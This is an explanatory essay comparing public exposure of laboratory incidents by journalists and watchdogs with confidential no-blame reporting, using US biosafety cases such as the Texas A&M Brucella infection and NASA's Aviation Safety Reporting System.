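# Public exposure or confidential no-blame reporting: how laboratories and AI developers learn from incidents

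## What laboratory incidents are and who hears of them

Laboratories that handle disease-causing microbes have accidents. Needles slip, tubes spill, air hoses come loose, and occasionally a worker falls ill. Someone in the laboratory then has to decide whether to tell a supervisor, a safety office, a government agency, other laboratories or the public. Biosafety is the field concerned with protecting workers and their surroundings from accidental exposure to infectious agents and toxins. People in the field have long disagreed about how widely incident reports should be shared and whom they should name.

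*Biological Laboratories* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, opens with an example of laboratory infections going unreported. In July 2000 a 35-year-old microbiologist in Alabama died of *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis and blood poisoning. In December a 52-year-old microbiologist at Michigan's state public health laboratory died of it too. Both had handled the bacterium at work shortly before. Between the two deaths, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked on professional e-mail lists for similar cases. It received 14 from around the world, spanning the preceding 15 years, none previously reported. GAO says eight of the 14 were fatal, but the correct number is six. CDC's *Laboratory-Acquired Meningococcal Disease* counts eight deaths among all 16 cases, including those in Alabama and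 Michigan, as does a later paper, *Assessing the risk of laboratory-acquired meningococcal disease* (2005).

GAO argued that earlier reports might have saved the two microbiologists, which is plausible given the details. In 15 of the 16 cases, the laboratory had worked without a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker. The Michigan microbiologist had taken the usual precautions for this organism, which did not include a cabinet. The guidelines recommended one only for steps that throw up droplets, such as centrifuging and grinding, and less was known about the risk of routine handling. The other 14 infections were evidence that could have changed the guidelines. CDC later estimated that US microbiologists who handled the bacterium caught the disease at a rate of 13 per 100,000 a year, against about 0.2 among adults of similar age.

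The hazard persisted after the lesson spread. In 2014 CDC described a laboratory that still handled the bacterium on an open bench and had not offered its microbiologists the recommended vaccine. Federal workplace inspectors issued three citations.

### Accidents, near misses and hazards

Safety specialists sort such events into a pyramid, with the rarest at the top. Accidents are events that caused harm, such as the infection in Alabama. Near misses, which are more common, are errors or failures that could have caused harm but did not. Hazards, the most common, are conditions that could lead to either, such as the habit of working with *N. meningitidis* on an open bench. "Incident" is the general word for both accidents and near misses, although GAO uses it only for near misses.

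How an incident is classified can affect when a funder hears of it, as a near miss at the University of Wisconsin–Madison shows. On December 9, 2019, the air hose of a researcher's respirator came off for a few seconds in the laboratory of Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist known for his influenza experiments. According to the university's *Dec. 9, 2019*, the researchers told the responsible official at once, the official told the federal regulator, and the researcher followed the quarantine procedure until medical advisers gave clearance. The university then judged that the event was neither an exposure nor a potential exposure under the criteria of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, so it did not notify NIH immediately. Its report to NIH (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2020) is dated February 10, two months after the event.

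Safety specialists are interested in the lower layers because accidents are too rare to learn much from. Near misses come from the same faults, happen more often, and are less risky for workers to admit. GAO adds that accidents are generally hard to conceal. That is true of a plane crash, but I doubt it is true of an infection, which can look like any other illness and may take weeks to appear.

 

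In 2019 a University of Illinois undergraduate who worked with salmonella fell ill with it and blamed undercooked turkey. The university's biosafety officer at first passed that on to NIH as a possible explanation, according to *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident* (2022), published by the news site The Intercept. Underreporting, the gap between the reportable events that happen and those that people report, therefore extends even to incidents that make someone ill. GAO cites a literature review that found 1,267 overt laboratory-acquired infections (infections caught through laboratory work) and 22 deaths in publications from 1979 to 1999. The reviewers considered these figures a substantial underestimate.

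### The route of one needlestick

*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024) describes four biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 is for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, level 2 includes *N. meningitidis*, and level 4 is for life-threatening agents such as Ebola virus. Levels 3 and 4 count as high containment, with controlled airflow and sealed rooms.

On Saturday, September 24, 2016, a graduate student was alone in a level 3 laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis. She was injecting mice infected with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and sometimes chronic arthritis. The needle went through both pairs of gloves and grazed her finger. She saw no blood, washed her hands and told nobody. The Intercept published the correspondence that followed as *Chikungunya Lab Infection Report to NIH* (2022), and it shows how the news passed from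 person to person.

The student should have told her supervisor first, and immediately. The virus was a recombinant strain, so the NIH Guidelines for genetically modified material applied. According to the NIH Office of Science Policy's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), even a potential exposure in high containment requires an immediate report. At level 2 only an overt exposure does, and other significant problems can be reported within 30 days. GAO lists the risk of punishment, stigma and the embarrassment of looking incompetent as reasons workers stay silent. The student developed a fever on Wednesday but didn't tell the head of her laboratory, the principal investigator, until Thursday evening, when she went to the emergency room. Scott Weaver, a chikungunya specialist, told The Intercept that patients carry the most virus in their blood one to four days after infection. Her silence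 also risked spreading the virus, because a mosquito that bit her in those days could have picked it up. She recovered, and nobody else is known to have caught it.

On Friday the principal investigator contacted the university's biosafety officer. This step is also compulsory. Virginia Tech, for example, tells its staff to report immediately to the biosafety officer, NIH and the institutional biosafety committee, which approves such experiments. A principal investigator who reports an incident invites scrutiny of the whole laboratory. The NIH form has a field for the investigator's name, but institutions are instructed to describe the people involved only by gender and position.

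The biosafety officer e-mailed NIH the same evening and alerted the committee's chairs. NIH had not funded the project, but institutions that take NIH funds must report mishaps with recombinant material. An institution risks correction and, as a last resort, the loss of its funding. NIH responded mildly in this case. It voiced concern that the exposure had gone unreported for four days (five, by the dates in the university's report), recommended more training and safer needles, and asked for nothing further.

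If the virus had been a select agent, one of the pathogens and toxins that US law regulates as severe threats to health or agriculture, the laboratory would have had to report to a different federal office. Laboratories must report an occupational exposure to a select agent immediately, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* page, and they have seven days to complete the form, according to the program's *FAQ*. An unmodified virus that is not a select agent falls under neither rule.

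Kawaoka's laboratory in Wisconsin had faced a much harsher response three years earlier, after a researcher did report an accident immediately. In November 2013 the researcher pricked his finger while drawing up liquid that contained a modified H5N1 bird flu virus, and he phoned the on-call manager. He spent a week in quarantine at home while his family moved to a hotel. According to The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols* (2022), NIH objected that the laboratory's procedures did not allow a needle for that task, and that the university planned home quarantine even for high-risk exposures. NIH also threatened to suspend or end Kawaoka's grant, which The Intercept did not find it doing in any other case it examined. Rebecca Moritz, then in the university's biosafety office, attributed the severity to the political controversy over flu experiments,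 but an NIH official denied this.

The pressure led the university to agree to use its hospital for high-risk quarantine, according to the letters in The Intercept's *UW Madison Lab Accident Reports to NIH*. It also led to a training slide that told staff "Cannot have more accidents" and, in the next line, that they "MUST report any incidents." NIH objected to the university's practices, not to its reporting, but it might never have learned of those practices without the report. A worker could reasonably conclude either that the practices had caused the trouble or that the report had.

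Other laboratories had no guaranteed way of hearing about the St. Louis needlestick. Gillum, Vogel and Moritz (2021) point out in *Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide and increase public trust* that the United States has no standardized system for reporting all biological incidents. Moritz is the former Wisconsin biosafety official. The biosafety profession's association had a database, but it held only cases from published papers. A case gets into a journal only if someone finds it scientifically interesting, and an institution that encourages publication may worry about bad press and lost funding.

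The university also did not have to tell the public, which found out six years later. The Intercept and two earlier requesters had obtained more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone who asks access to federal records, with exemptions. Outside attention can also prompt overdue reports. In 2015 a journalist's question led the University of Minnesota to discover four incidents, one of them from 2013, that an employee had never passed on to NIH. The employee lost responsibility for reporting incidents to NIH.

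### Publicity, confidentiality and blame

The Intercept's disclosure is an example of public exposure, in which outsiders such as journalists, watchdog groups, legislators or victims disclose an incident without the institution's consent. In voluntary publication, the institution discloses the incident itself. Boston University's *NEIDL Incident Report Q4 2020* (2021), from its high-containment laboratory, includes incidents as minor as a research assistant pricking her finger on a sterile needle while unwrapping it. Some incidents are disclosed both ways. The University of Wisconsin–Madison has posted its own account of the detached air hose, and in *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety* (2023) it accused the journalist Alison Young of distorting that incident and the 2013 one.

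Instead of going public, a worker can report to a safety reporting system, which collects reports of incidents and hazards, analyzes them and sends back lessons. If a report is anonymous, even the people who receive it don't know who sent it. This protects the sender best, because a court cannot obtain a name that nobody has, but the analysts cannot ask follow-up questions or tell the sender what came of the report. Anonymity also fails in small groups. The student in St. Louis was the only person in the laboratory that Saturday, so any useful description of the event would have identified her. With a confidential report, the receiver knows the sender's name and promises not to reveal it. Analysts can then call back, but the worker has to trust the promise.

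De-identification makes the promise easier to keep. Analysts remove anything that could identify the person or institution involved. They may do this only in the summaries they circulate or, after follow-up, in the original report as well. If they destroy the identifying details in the original, a subpoena cannot recover them.

Limited immunity deals with punishment rather than secrecy. It exempts people who report in time from certain penalties, with stated exceptions. US aviation's reporting system, for example, excludes criminal and negligent conduct. No-blame reporting is the broader principle that people should not be punished for errors they admit. The reasoning is that penalizing one worker leaves the faulty equipment or procedure in place for the next. A just culture limits this principle to honest mistakes and allows punishment for reckless or deliberate acts. The grazed finger in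 St. Louis is easily classed as an honest mistake. The days of silence and the Wisconsin researcher's use of a needle for a task that the procedures did not allow are harder to classify, and someone has to judge them.

Reporting can also be mandatory or voluntary. GAO found that mandatory systems suit enforcement and serious accidents, voluntary systems suit learning from near misses, and many industries use both.

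### Three positions

Advocates of public exposure hold that institutions correct their failings when outsiders can see them, and otherwise hide them. Advocates of confidential, no-blame reporting, who take aviation as their model, hold that workers disclose far more when the disclosure cannot hurt them, and that safety depends on what they disclose. A third position is that institutions should publish accidents, where harm occurred, but keep reports of near misses protected.

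The disagreement is over three questions. The first is whether the prospect of publicity makes workers and institutions report less or leads them to disclose what they would otherwise have hidden. The second is which arrangement leads to fewer infections and releases, which cannot be determined from a count of reports alone. The third is who checks that anyone has acted on reports that stay secret.

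## The case for public exposure

Edward Hammond directed the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group in Austin, Texas, that asked American laboratories for their safety records. He had filed more than 1,000 requests by October 2007, when he told a House subcommittee that laboratories would work more safely "with the public able to look over their shoulder" (*Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, 2007). Alison Young, the journalist whose account of the Wisconsin incidents the university disputed, reached a similar view through her own reporting. Her book *Pandora's Gamble* (2023) describes an oversight system in which laboratories largely police themselves and the public seldom learns of their accidents.

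### The neighbors' right to know

Hammond told Congress that "the public's right to know about lab accidents is largely ignored." One of his examples was the University of California at Berkeley, which in late 2005 received dozens of samples that it believed contained a fairly harmless organism. They actually contained the bacterium that causes Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which can spread through the air in a laboratory. Staff handled the samples without adequate precautions until someone noticed the mistake. According to Hammond, the university never told the community.

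Most laboratory accidents endanger only the people in the room, but some spread disease outside the laboratory. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, discusses a review by the World Organisation for Animal Health, the World Health Organization and several institutes of accidents reported worldwide between 2000 and 2021. The reviewers found 309 people with laboratory-acquired infections and 16 escapes of pathogens from containment, some of which spread considerably in the community. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) gives examples. In Beijing in 2004, two researchers caught the SARS virus at work, between six and 11 other people caught it in turn, and one researcher's mother died. At Pirbright in England in 2007, pipes between two laboratories very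 likely leaked foot-and-mouth virus. Farmers lost herds at four sites, and Britain's meat exports suffered for months.

The argument from rights holds even if disclosure makes no laboratory safer. People who live near a laboratory may have a right to know that a pathogen has escaped, however disclosure affects reporting elsewhere. But this argument gives them a much weaker claim to hear about a pricked finger or an infection that rarely spreads between people, so disclosing those incidents publicly needs a different justification.

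### Who gains from silence

Like workers and laboratories, the agencies and governments that sponsor the research have reasons to keep an accident quiet. Manheim and Lewis point out that these sponsors have reputations to protect too. This supports the case for involving outsiders, because there is reason to doubt the official who receives the report as well as the institution that sends it.

Hammond illustrated this with NIH, which pays for research and also oversees the biosafety committees of the institutions it funds. In July 2004 he complained about the Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, later renamed the Venter Institute. It had about 150 active projects, and its committee had met twice in its history. NIH wrote to the institute three months later, and it admitted that nine projects had never had a proper review. Some of them involved the bacteria that cause plague and glanders.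 NIH called to confirm that the committee had now reviewed the nine, thanked the institute for its attention to compliance and closed the case. A month later NIH announced the appointment of one of the scientists responsible to a national advisory board on biosecurity.

This is the complainant's account, and he concedes that none of the nine projects involved large quantities of pathogens. NIH may have thought a late review was a sufficient remedy. But when Hammond asked again in July 2006, the committee had not met again.

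CDC, which regulates select agents, refused all of Hammond's requests for records about them. In September 2007 it would neither confirm nor deny that its report on Texas A&M University existed, although the *Dallas Morning News* had already put the report on its website. CDC had reason to be cautious, since such records can help a thief. Hammond answered that blacking out room numbers and details of security systems would remove that risk.

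### Texas A&M, 2006 to 2008

The report that CDC would not acknowledge came from Hammond's best-known case. GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony for the same hearing, gives the fullest official account of how that case began.

On February 9, 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella*, a select agent, into an airborne mist. *Brucella* causes brucellosis, which brings fever and fatigue and in severe cases can reach the brain. She was an experienced tuberculosis scientist who knew how to run the aerosol chamber, but she had no training in *Brucella* and no federal approval to work with it. She wore loose-fitting protective glasses, which are adequate for tuberculosis because people catch it by breathing it in. *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes, and investigators concluded that it entered hers while she was cleaning the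 chamber.

She fell ill more than six weeks later, and a doctor diagnosed flu. She remembered the experiment only when a specialist found an unidentified microbe in her blood. The state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on April 16, 66 days after the exposure (GAO says 62, which doesn't match its own dates). She told the university. Federal rules required the university to notify CDC immediately, but it did not do so for a year.

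Texas A&M also did not report that blood tests on three other workers had shown signs of infection with *Coxiella burnetii*, the select agent that causes Q fever. According to The Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*, a hospital had phoned the results to the head of the workers' laboratory and to the university's biosafety officer.

In November 2006 GAO staff visited the campus and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the incidents were in the room, but none mentioned them. The biosafety officer later gave GAO a report on the *Brucella* case that was dated June 17, 2006, but also discussed events of 2007. He said he was an industrial hygienist with no training in biosafety and had taken on the job when his predecessor retired.

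Hammond had meanwhile asked for the university's accident records under the Texas Public Information Act. The first reply was one page long, but the total grew to about 3,000 pages after months of letters and the involvement of the county's district attorney, who enforces the act. GAO says he discovered the lapse "by chance," in unrelated papers obtained under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, like Hammond, attributes the discovery to the Texas law, which is the one that applies to a state university. The decisive e-mails reached him on the night of April 10, 2007, according to the New Zealand news site Scoop.

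The university notified CDC that month. On April 20 CDC halted all *Brucella* work in the affected laboratory and all experiments on campus that made select agents airborne. Its inspectors then came across the Q fever results, which the university reported on April 24. In a June 30 memo, which the Sunshine Project released, CDC extended the ban to all work with select agents at the university. A CDC spokesman told CIDRAP News that the agency had never issued so broad an order (*CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*).

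Eighteen investigators arrived at Texas A&M in late July. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) summarizes their 21-page report. Three vials of a select agent were missing, unapproved people had handled select agents on at least seven occasions, and an aerosol chamber for animal studies opened directly into the laboratory. In September the university gave Hammond another 3,862 pages. According to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M chief vows to fix biodefense lab problems*, these showed that a graduate student had accidentally injected her hand with *Brucella* in April 2004, and that CDC had apparently not been told.

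Texas A&M first proposed a fine of $10,000, in line with earlier penalties for select agent violations, most of which were about $12,000 to $50,000, as The Scientist reported in *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. On February 20, 2008, the university announced that the Department of Health and Human Services had accepted $1 million. That was the largest such fine to date, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008), though the rules allowed $500,000 for each of more than a dozen violations. The university's new president, Elsa Murano, said she had offered a large sum so that research could resume sooner. Biodefense made up 1% of the university's $570 million in annual research spending, so the fine equaled about two months of biodefense spending, while the suspension had already lasted more than seven months.

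The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) lists the settlement in *Select Agents and Toxins* under August 16, 2008, six months after it was announced, and does not name the university. The university denied liability, as does everyone who settles with that office. Of the 13 allegations, one is the failure to report exposures and another is the failure to investigate the three workers' blood tests. The other 11 concern matters such as training, inventory, access and unapproved experiments. An institution that reports an infection promptly can still face allegations like these, because inspectors who come to investigate the infection will also examine the rest of its work.

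The university installed swipe-card locks and video cameras and began reporting incidents to CDC. It also fired the people who had acted irresponsibly, according to Representative Gene Green in the hearing transcript, *Germs, Viruses, and Secrets* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2008). In February 2008, Murano was still waiting for the CDC visit that could lift the suspension.

Without Hammond, the researcher would still have been diagnosed and made her report to the university. A confidential channel between workers and their university would have added little, since both she and the hospital had told the people who were supposed to know. The reports did not get from the university to its regulator, and the official checks on that step did not work. GAO asked a direct question and got no answer. CDC had inspected the campus on February 22, 2006, 13 days after the exposure, and listed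 47 departures from good practice, but none was among the violations it found later. It could not have discovered an infection that nobody yet suspected, but Hammond thought it should have noticed unapproved people handling pathogens.

The records request therefore led to the notification to CDC, both orders, the July investigation and the fine. A later inspection or a disaffected employee might eventually have exposed the case, though nothing suggests that either was about to. The hearing is less clearly a result of the request, because GAO had started its study of high-containment laboratories in August 2006 and Congress would probably have taken up the subject anyway.

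Publicity worked at Texas A&M because it reached an agency that could close laboratories. Hammond achieved less with NIH, which could withhold grants but had no regulatory power. He sent it about 150 written complaints over four years and concluded that the system had not significantly improved. His requests sometimes got an inactive committee to do a little. The University of Georgia's committee appears to have met for the first time on March 23, 2006, a few days after he had asked for its minutes again. The members spent the meeting introducing themselves and discussing the committee's purpose.

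The method also depends on someone requesting the records. The Sunshine Project suspended operations in February 2008, the month of the fine. Young and her colleagues at USA Today later used public records in the same way and in 2015 reported hundreds of mistakes, violations and near misses at laboratories across the country.

### What outsiders can count

Without a list of incidents, outsiders must rely on the word of the institutions concerned to estimate how often dangerous pathogens infect workers or escape. Manheim and Lewis tried to compile one by searching for every publicly known accident or deliberate release from 1975 to 2016 that involved a pathogen usable as a weapon or needing similar safeguards. They found 71. A review of papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, had found only three of these. The federal select agent program's reports to Congress contained more,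 and outsiders have those for 2003 to 2015 because a private citizen, John Greenewald, requested them. Yet many incidents that the Sunshine Project found are missing from the federal reports for the same years.

Disclosed records can also reveal a pattern that no single institution would see. In December 2005, two months before the *Brucella* infection, three workers at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York tested positive for tuberculosis after experiments in a Madison aerosol chamber. Hammond noticed that Texas A&M had used the same device. Manheim and Lewis also link it to exposures at two other universities. A warning in January 2006 might have made the Texas researchers more careful with the chamber, much as earlier reports of meningitis might have saved the microbiologists in Alabama and Michigan. Hammond needed the institutions' names to find the pattern, because he had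 to know whom to ask. But the warning would have needed to name only the chamber, so a confidential system could have sent it just as well.

The list still has large gaps. Sixteen of the 71 entries come from the federal reports and name no institution. A typical entry records that somebody in the United States caught brucellosis in 2010 and gives no cause. The University of New Mexico released records of two needlesticks in successive years but blacked out the name of the second pathogen. Entries become more frequent after 2003, when the period covered by the Sunshine Project's requests begins. Manheim and Lewis think the lack of earlier cases reflects poor records more than safer laboratories, although biodefense work did expand after 2001. They treat their total as a lower bound. It is a rough one, since the published table classes smallpox as a bacterium, places Singapore in the United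 States and seems to enter one 1978 outbreak on Plum Island, New York, twice.

Even a perfect list of accidents would not give an accident rate, because a rate also requires the number of laboratories or workers. GAO asked 12 federal agencies how many level 3 and level 4 laboratories the country had, and none of them knew.

The Chatham House review had the same difficulty on a world scale. It counted 309 infections over 21 years, whereas earlier surveys had counted nearly 4,000 by 1976. The two figures are hard to compare because some of those surveys had asked laboratory staff directly about unreported accidents, while the review relied on published papers and official reports. The reviewers concluded that they could not establish a trend, and that published cases were probably a tiny fraction of the real number. The larger figure came partly from asking workers, which is a problem for the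 view that outsiders with records requests are the best source of data.

Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023), a comment published with the paper, says that "Transparency is critical to understanding and mitigating the risks." Ross and Harper agree with Hammond and Young that too little is known, but their remedy differs from Hammond's. They want national systems that record accidents and near misses and analyze their causes, and they do not propose that journalists and watchdogs uncover the missing information. They also warn that workers will not report if they fear reprisals.

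### Does exposure teach concealment?

The main objection to public exposure is that every institution watching a case like Texas A&M learns not to record its own accidents. Hammond said after the million-dollar fine that publicity was probably the bigger deterrent, but it may deter people from writing down lapses as well as from committing them.

Some of the best evidence for this objection is in Hammond's own testimony. He listed more than a dozen incidents at other institutions, nearly all from committee minutes, and acknowledged that the list was mostly skewed toward institutions that had been more open. The University of Texas at El Paso and a University of Texas health center in Tyler told him they had no record of any possible exposure in seven years. He did not find this credible, but he had nothing to publish about them except the denial.

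In November 2006 he complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to release their minutes, and the results support the same conclusion. By the following September, eight of the companies had produced at least some minutes, while seventeen had withdrawn their committees from NIH's register and produced none. Many companies belonged to the system voluntarily and could leave. Pressure that drives a company out of oversight may still work on a university, because it cannot leave if it depends on NIH grants.

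Advocates of exposure reply that laboratories usually hid incidents anyway. Texas A&M kept quiet in April 2006 and again when GAO asked in November, before anyone had exposed it. Manheim and Lewis observe that the vast majority of known incidents came to light only in retrospect, often because somebody else revealed them. Hammond went further and claimed that exposure had increased reporting. According to the subcommittee's chairman, more than a third of the 100-odd incident reports that CDC had received in four years dated from 2007, though an increase in laboratories or accidents could also explain that. Two other Texas universities sent Hammond accident reports, all dated after the Texas A&M story, and said they had no earlier records. He recognized that they might have been hiding old accidents or might never have recorded them. Neither explanation suggests that publicity had made them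 less candid.

The improvement at Texas A&M was less secure than it looked. Hammond told the subcommittee that the university "has led the way" in reporting its accidents. On the same day, GAO testified that the university had at first reported every worker whose blood showed raised antibodies, but had then stopped. The university had told CDC that it thought an exposure counted only once symptoms appeared. CDC officials thought it unwise to wait for symptoms, but they admitted that the term "exposure" needed a clearer definition.

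The university's interim president, Eddie Davis, also testified at the hearing. He and several others, including Representative Michael Burgess, favored no-blame reporting for laboratory employees and managers, according to CIDRAP News' *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs*. Burgess said it already worked in aviation.

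## The aviation case for confidential, no-blame reporting

When advocates of no-blame reporting point to aviation, they usually mean the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects accounts of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licenses, pays for ASRS but does not run it. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it has learned.

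### How the system began

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The plane hit a mountain near Berryville, Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place, at night, and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that sets out the case for confidential reporting, the pilots realized their mistake only after landing. They reported it to United's new internal reporting program, and the airline warned its other pilots. TWA's pilots weren't warned because the airlines had no system for sharing such warnings.

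According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, United had also told the FAA that the wording of approach clearances confused some of its crews. Linda Connell, a later director of ASRS, said the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information." If that is right, the regulator lacked a way to use reports as well as a way to collect them.

The FAA started its own reporting program on April 30, 1975. In the circular announcing it, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency conceded that many incidents might go unreported because people feared enforcement. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or willful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself, on a form that asked for a name and signature.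 A sender who wanted anonymity had to request it, and the FAA would grant it only as far as the law permitted.

Hardly anyone used the program. AOPA says the FAA had received no reports after six months. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), a BMJ study of reporting systems outside medicine, says the program received few because people feared retribution despite the guarantees. In August 1975 the FAA agreed to let the reports go instead to NASA, which did aviation research and had no power to punish pilots. ASRS opened on April 15, 1976, and took in 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, its summary of that quarter.

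A more generous waiver cannot explain the difference. William Reynard, then the director of ASRS, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA's broad original waiver stayed in force until July 1979. But the reports now went to a different recipient, which promised more firmly to protect the sender. Some of the difference may also have come from pilots' and controllers' organizations, which NASA had brought into the planning and which promoted the system to their members. Still, workers seem to have cared more about who would read their reports than about how broad the waiver was. Reynard thought a reporting system might conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties, but not without a promise that nobody would use the reports against the people who sent them.

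The laboratories in St. Louis and Wisconsin had no such neutral recipient, since their reports went to NIH.

### One altitude error, step by step

Suppose an air traffic controller clears a flight to descend to 11,000 feet and the captain sets 10,000 on the autopilot. The first officer notices the error as the plane passes 10,400 feet, and they climb back. No other aircraft is near and nobody is hurt, but the crew has violated federal regulations by departing from its clearance.

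The captain, first officer and controller can each report the error to ASRS online or by post. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which contains the current rules, FAA also invites reports from flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators and "any other person". There is no general deadline, but a pilot who wants the waiver must file within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware of it or should have. AOPA's *Time to file a NASA report* explains that an earlier version of the rules counted the deadline only from the flight itself, which did not help pilots who learned of their mistakes later.

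The form has an identity strip with the captain's name and contact details, and a space to describe the event freely. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which covers the system up to the end of 2023. ASRS analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They look first for crimes and accidents, which ASRS does not protect. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents publicly. It leaves the sender's name on both kinds of report.

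The altitude error is neither, so it stays in the system. If the first officer and the controller have also reported it, the analysts combine the three accounts into one record. An analyst may then phone the captain to ask, for instance, whether the controller spoke quickly or the captain was doing something else at the time. Reynard explains that the program's mandate forbids analysts from checking the story with anyone else, and that the program could not afford to investigate incidents anyway.

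After the call, the analyst deletes the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify the flight. NASA stamps the identity strip with the date and returns it to the captain without keeping a copy. NASA destroys the original report once the analysis is complete. The captain then holds the only proof of having filed, and NASA has no name to give to a court or to the FAA. Because the report is confidential until NASA makes it anonymous, analysts can question the captain first. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over.

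If the report points to a hazard, ASRS alerts whoever can remove it. In 2023, for example, it warned that two charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said it should have the charts corrected by October 5. If the captain simply set the wrong number, an alert would be pointless, but the account may still go into a public database or into CALLBACK, a monthly newsletter that has printed extracts from reports since 1979. Other pilots can then read how the mistake happened without knowing who made it.

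Many reports do not get that far. Connell told the news site InvestigateWest that the staff reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them, because funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept reaching record highs. NASA keeps only a broad classification of the rest, so a captain who reports an altitude error cannot be sure that anyone else will learn from it.

### What the immunity covers

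The captain gets two kinds of protection. The first, which Reynard calls "use immunity", comes from a federal aviation regulation adopted in 1979 (14 CFR 91.25). It bars the FAA from using a report submitted to NASA under the program, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The only exceptions are information about criminal offenses and accidents.

The regulation does not stop the FAA from acting on what it learns elsewhere. If the controller's office tells the FAA about the altitude error, the FAA can open a case against the captain on that evidence. The second protection, which Reynard calls transactional immunity, then becomes important. The captain produces the stamped strip. The FAA may still find that the captain committed a violation, but under the 2021 circular it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the captain's certificate if four conditions hold:

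- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offense, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within the 10 days.

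The two protections have different exceptions. A pilot who deliberately flies too low to get under bad weather cannot claim the waiver. But the FAA still may not use the pilot's report unless the flight ended in an accident or the pilot committed a crime. Pilots can therefore admit to deliberate violations without giving the FAA evidence against them, although they gain no protection if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

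The waiver was broader in 1975, when one person's report protected everyone involved in a violation. Now each person must file. A pilot found in violation is also ineligible for another waiver for the next five years, but not for the protection of section 91.25. FAA officials had worried from the start that ASRS would undermine enforcement, according to *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, and the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether it should exist. Reynard, whose program depended on pilots' goodwill, thought the change had probably saved ASRS, because the broader waiver would have become impossible to defend and its end would have brought down the program too.

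Both protections bind only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline a pilot whose mistake it discovers. Many airlines have their own Aviation Safety Action Programs, usually by agreement with the pilots' union and the FAA. Pilots who report to the company through these programs get limited immunity from FAA discipline. NASA's *ASRS* welcomes the programs but warns that a company may suppress information that embarrasses it, and that its lessons may never reach other companies, as happened with United's warning in 1974.

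### Why ask the person who made the mistake

Reynard's argument starts with the shortcomings of accident investigations. Accidents are rare, and investigators can generally establish what happened but have more trouble establishing why. The pilots often die, and those who survive may face ruinous lawsuits if they admit a mistake.

A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude is alive, probably faces no lawsuit and is often the only person who can explain what went wrong. To an observer at Dulles in October 1974, the United flight would have looked like a normal landing. The distraction, fatigue or misreading behind an error leaves even less evidence. When Reynard wrote, ASRS had been operating for 19 years and had received more than 297,000 reports. In more than 70% of them, analysts could find human error that the reporter had admitted.

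When only the person who made an error knows about it, a regulator's threat of punishment makes others less likely to find out. Punishment may still be worthwhile if it makes people more careful, but it does little to prevent honest slips, because the captain who set 10,000 feet believed the number was right. Even before 1975, the FAA had learned from a reporting program for near collisions that people's willingness to report depended largely on whether the agency could keep them anonymous.

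The last part of the argument is that near misses are numerous enough to reveal patterns. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter on the strengths and weaknesses of reporting systems, cites two classic studies of industrial safety. For every serious accident, one estimated 300 near misses and the other 600 incidents without visible damage. Near misses also show what prevented an accident. ASRS analysts record both what went wrong and what helped the crew recover, such as the first officer's glance at the altimeter.

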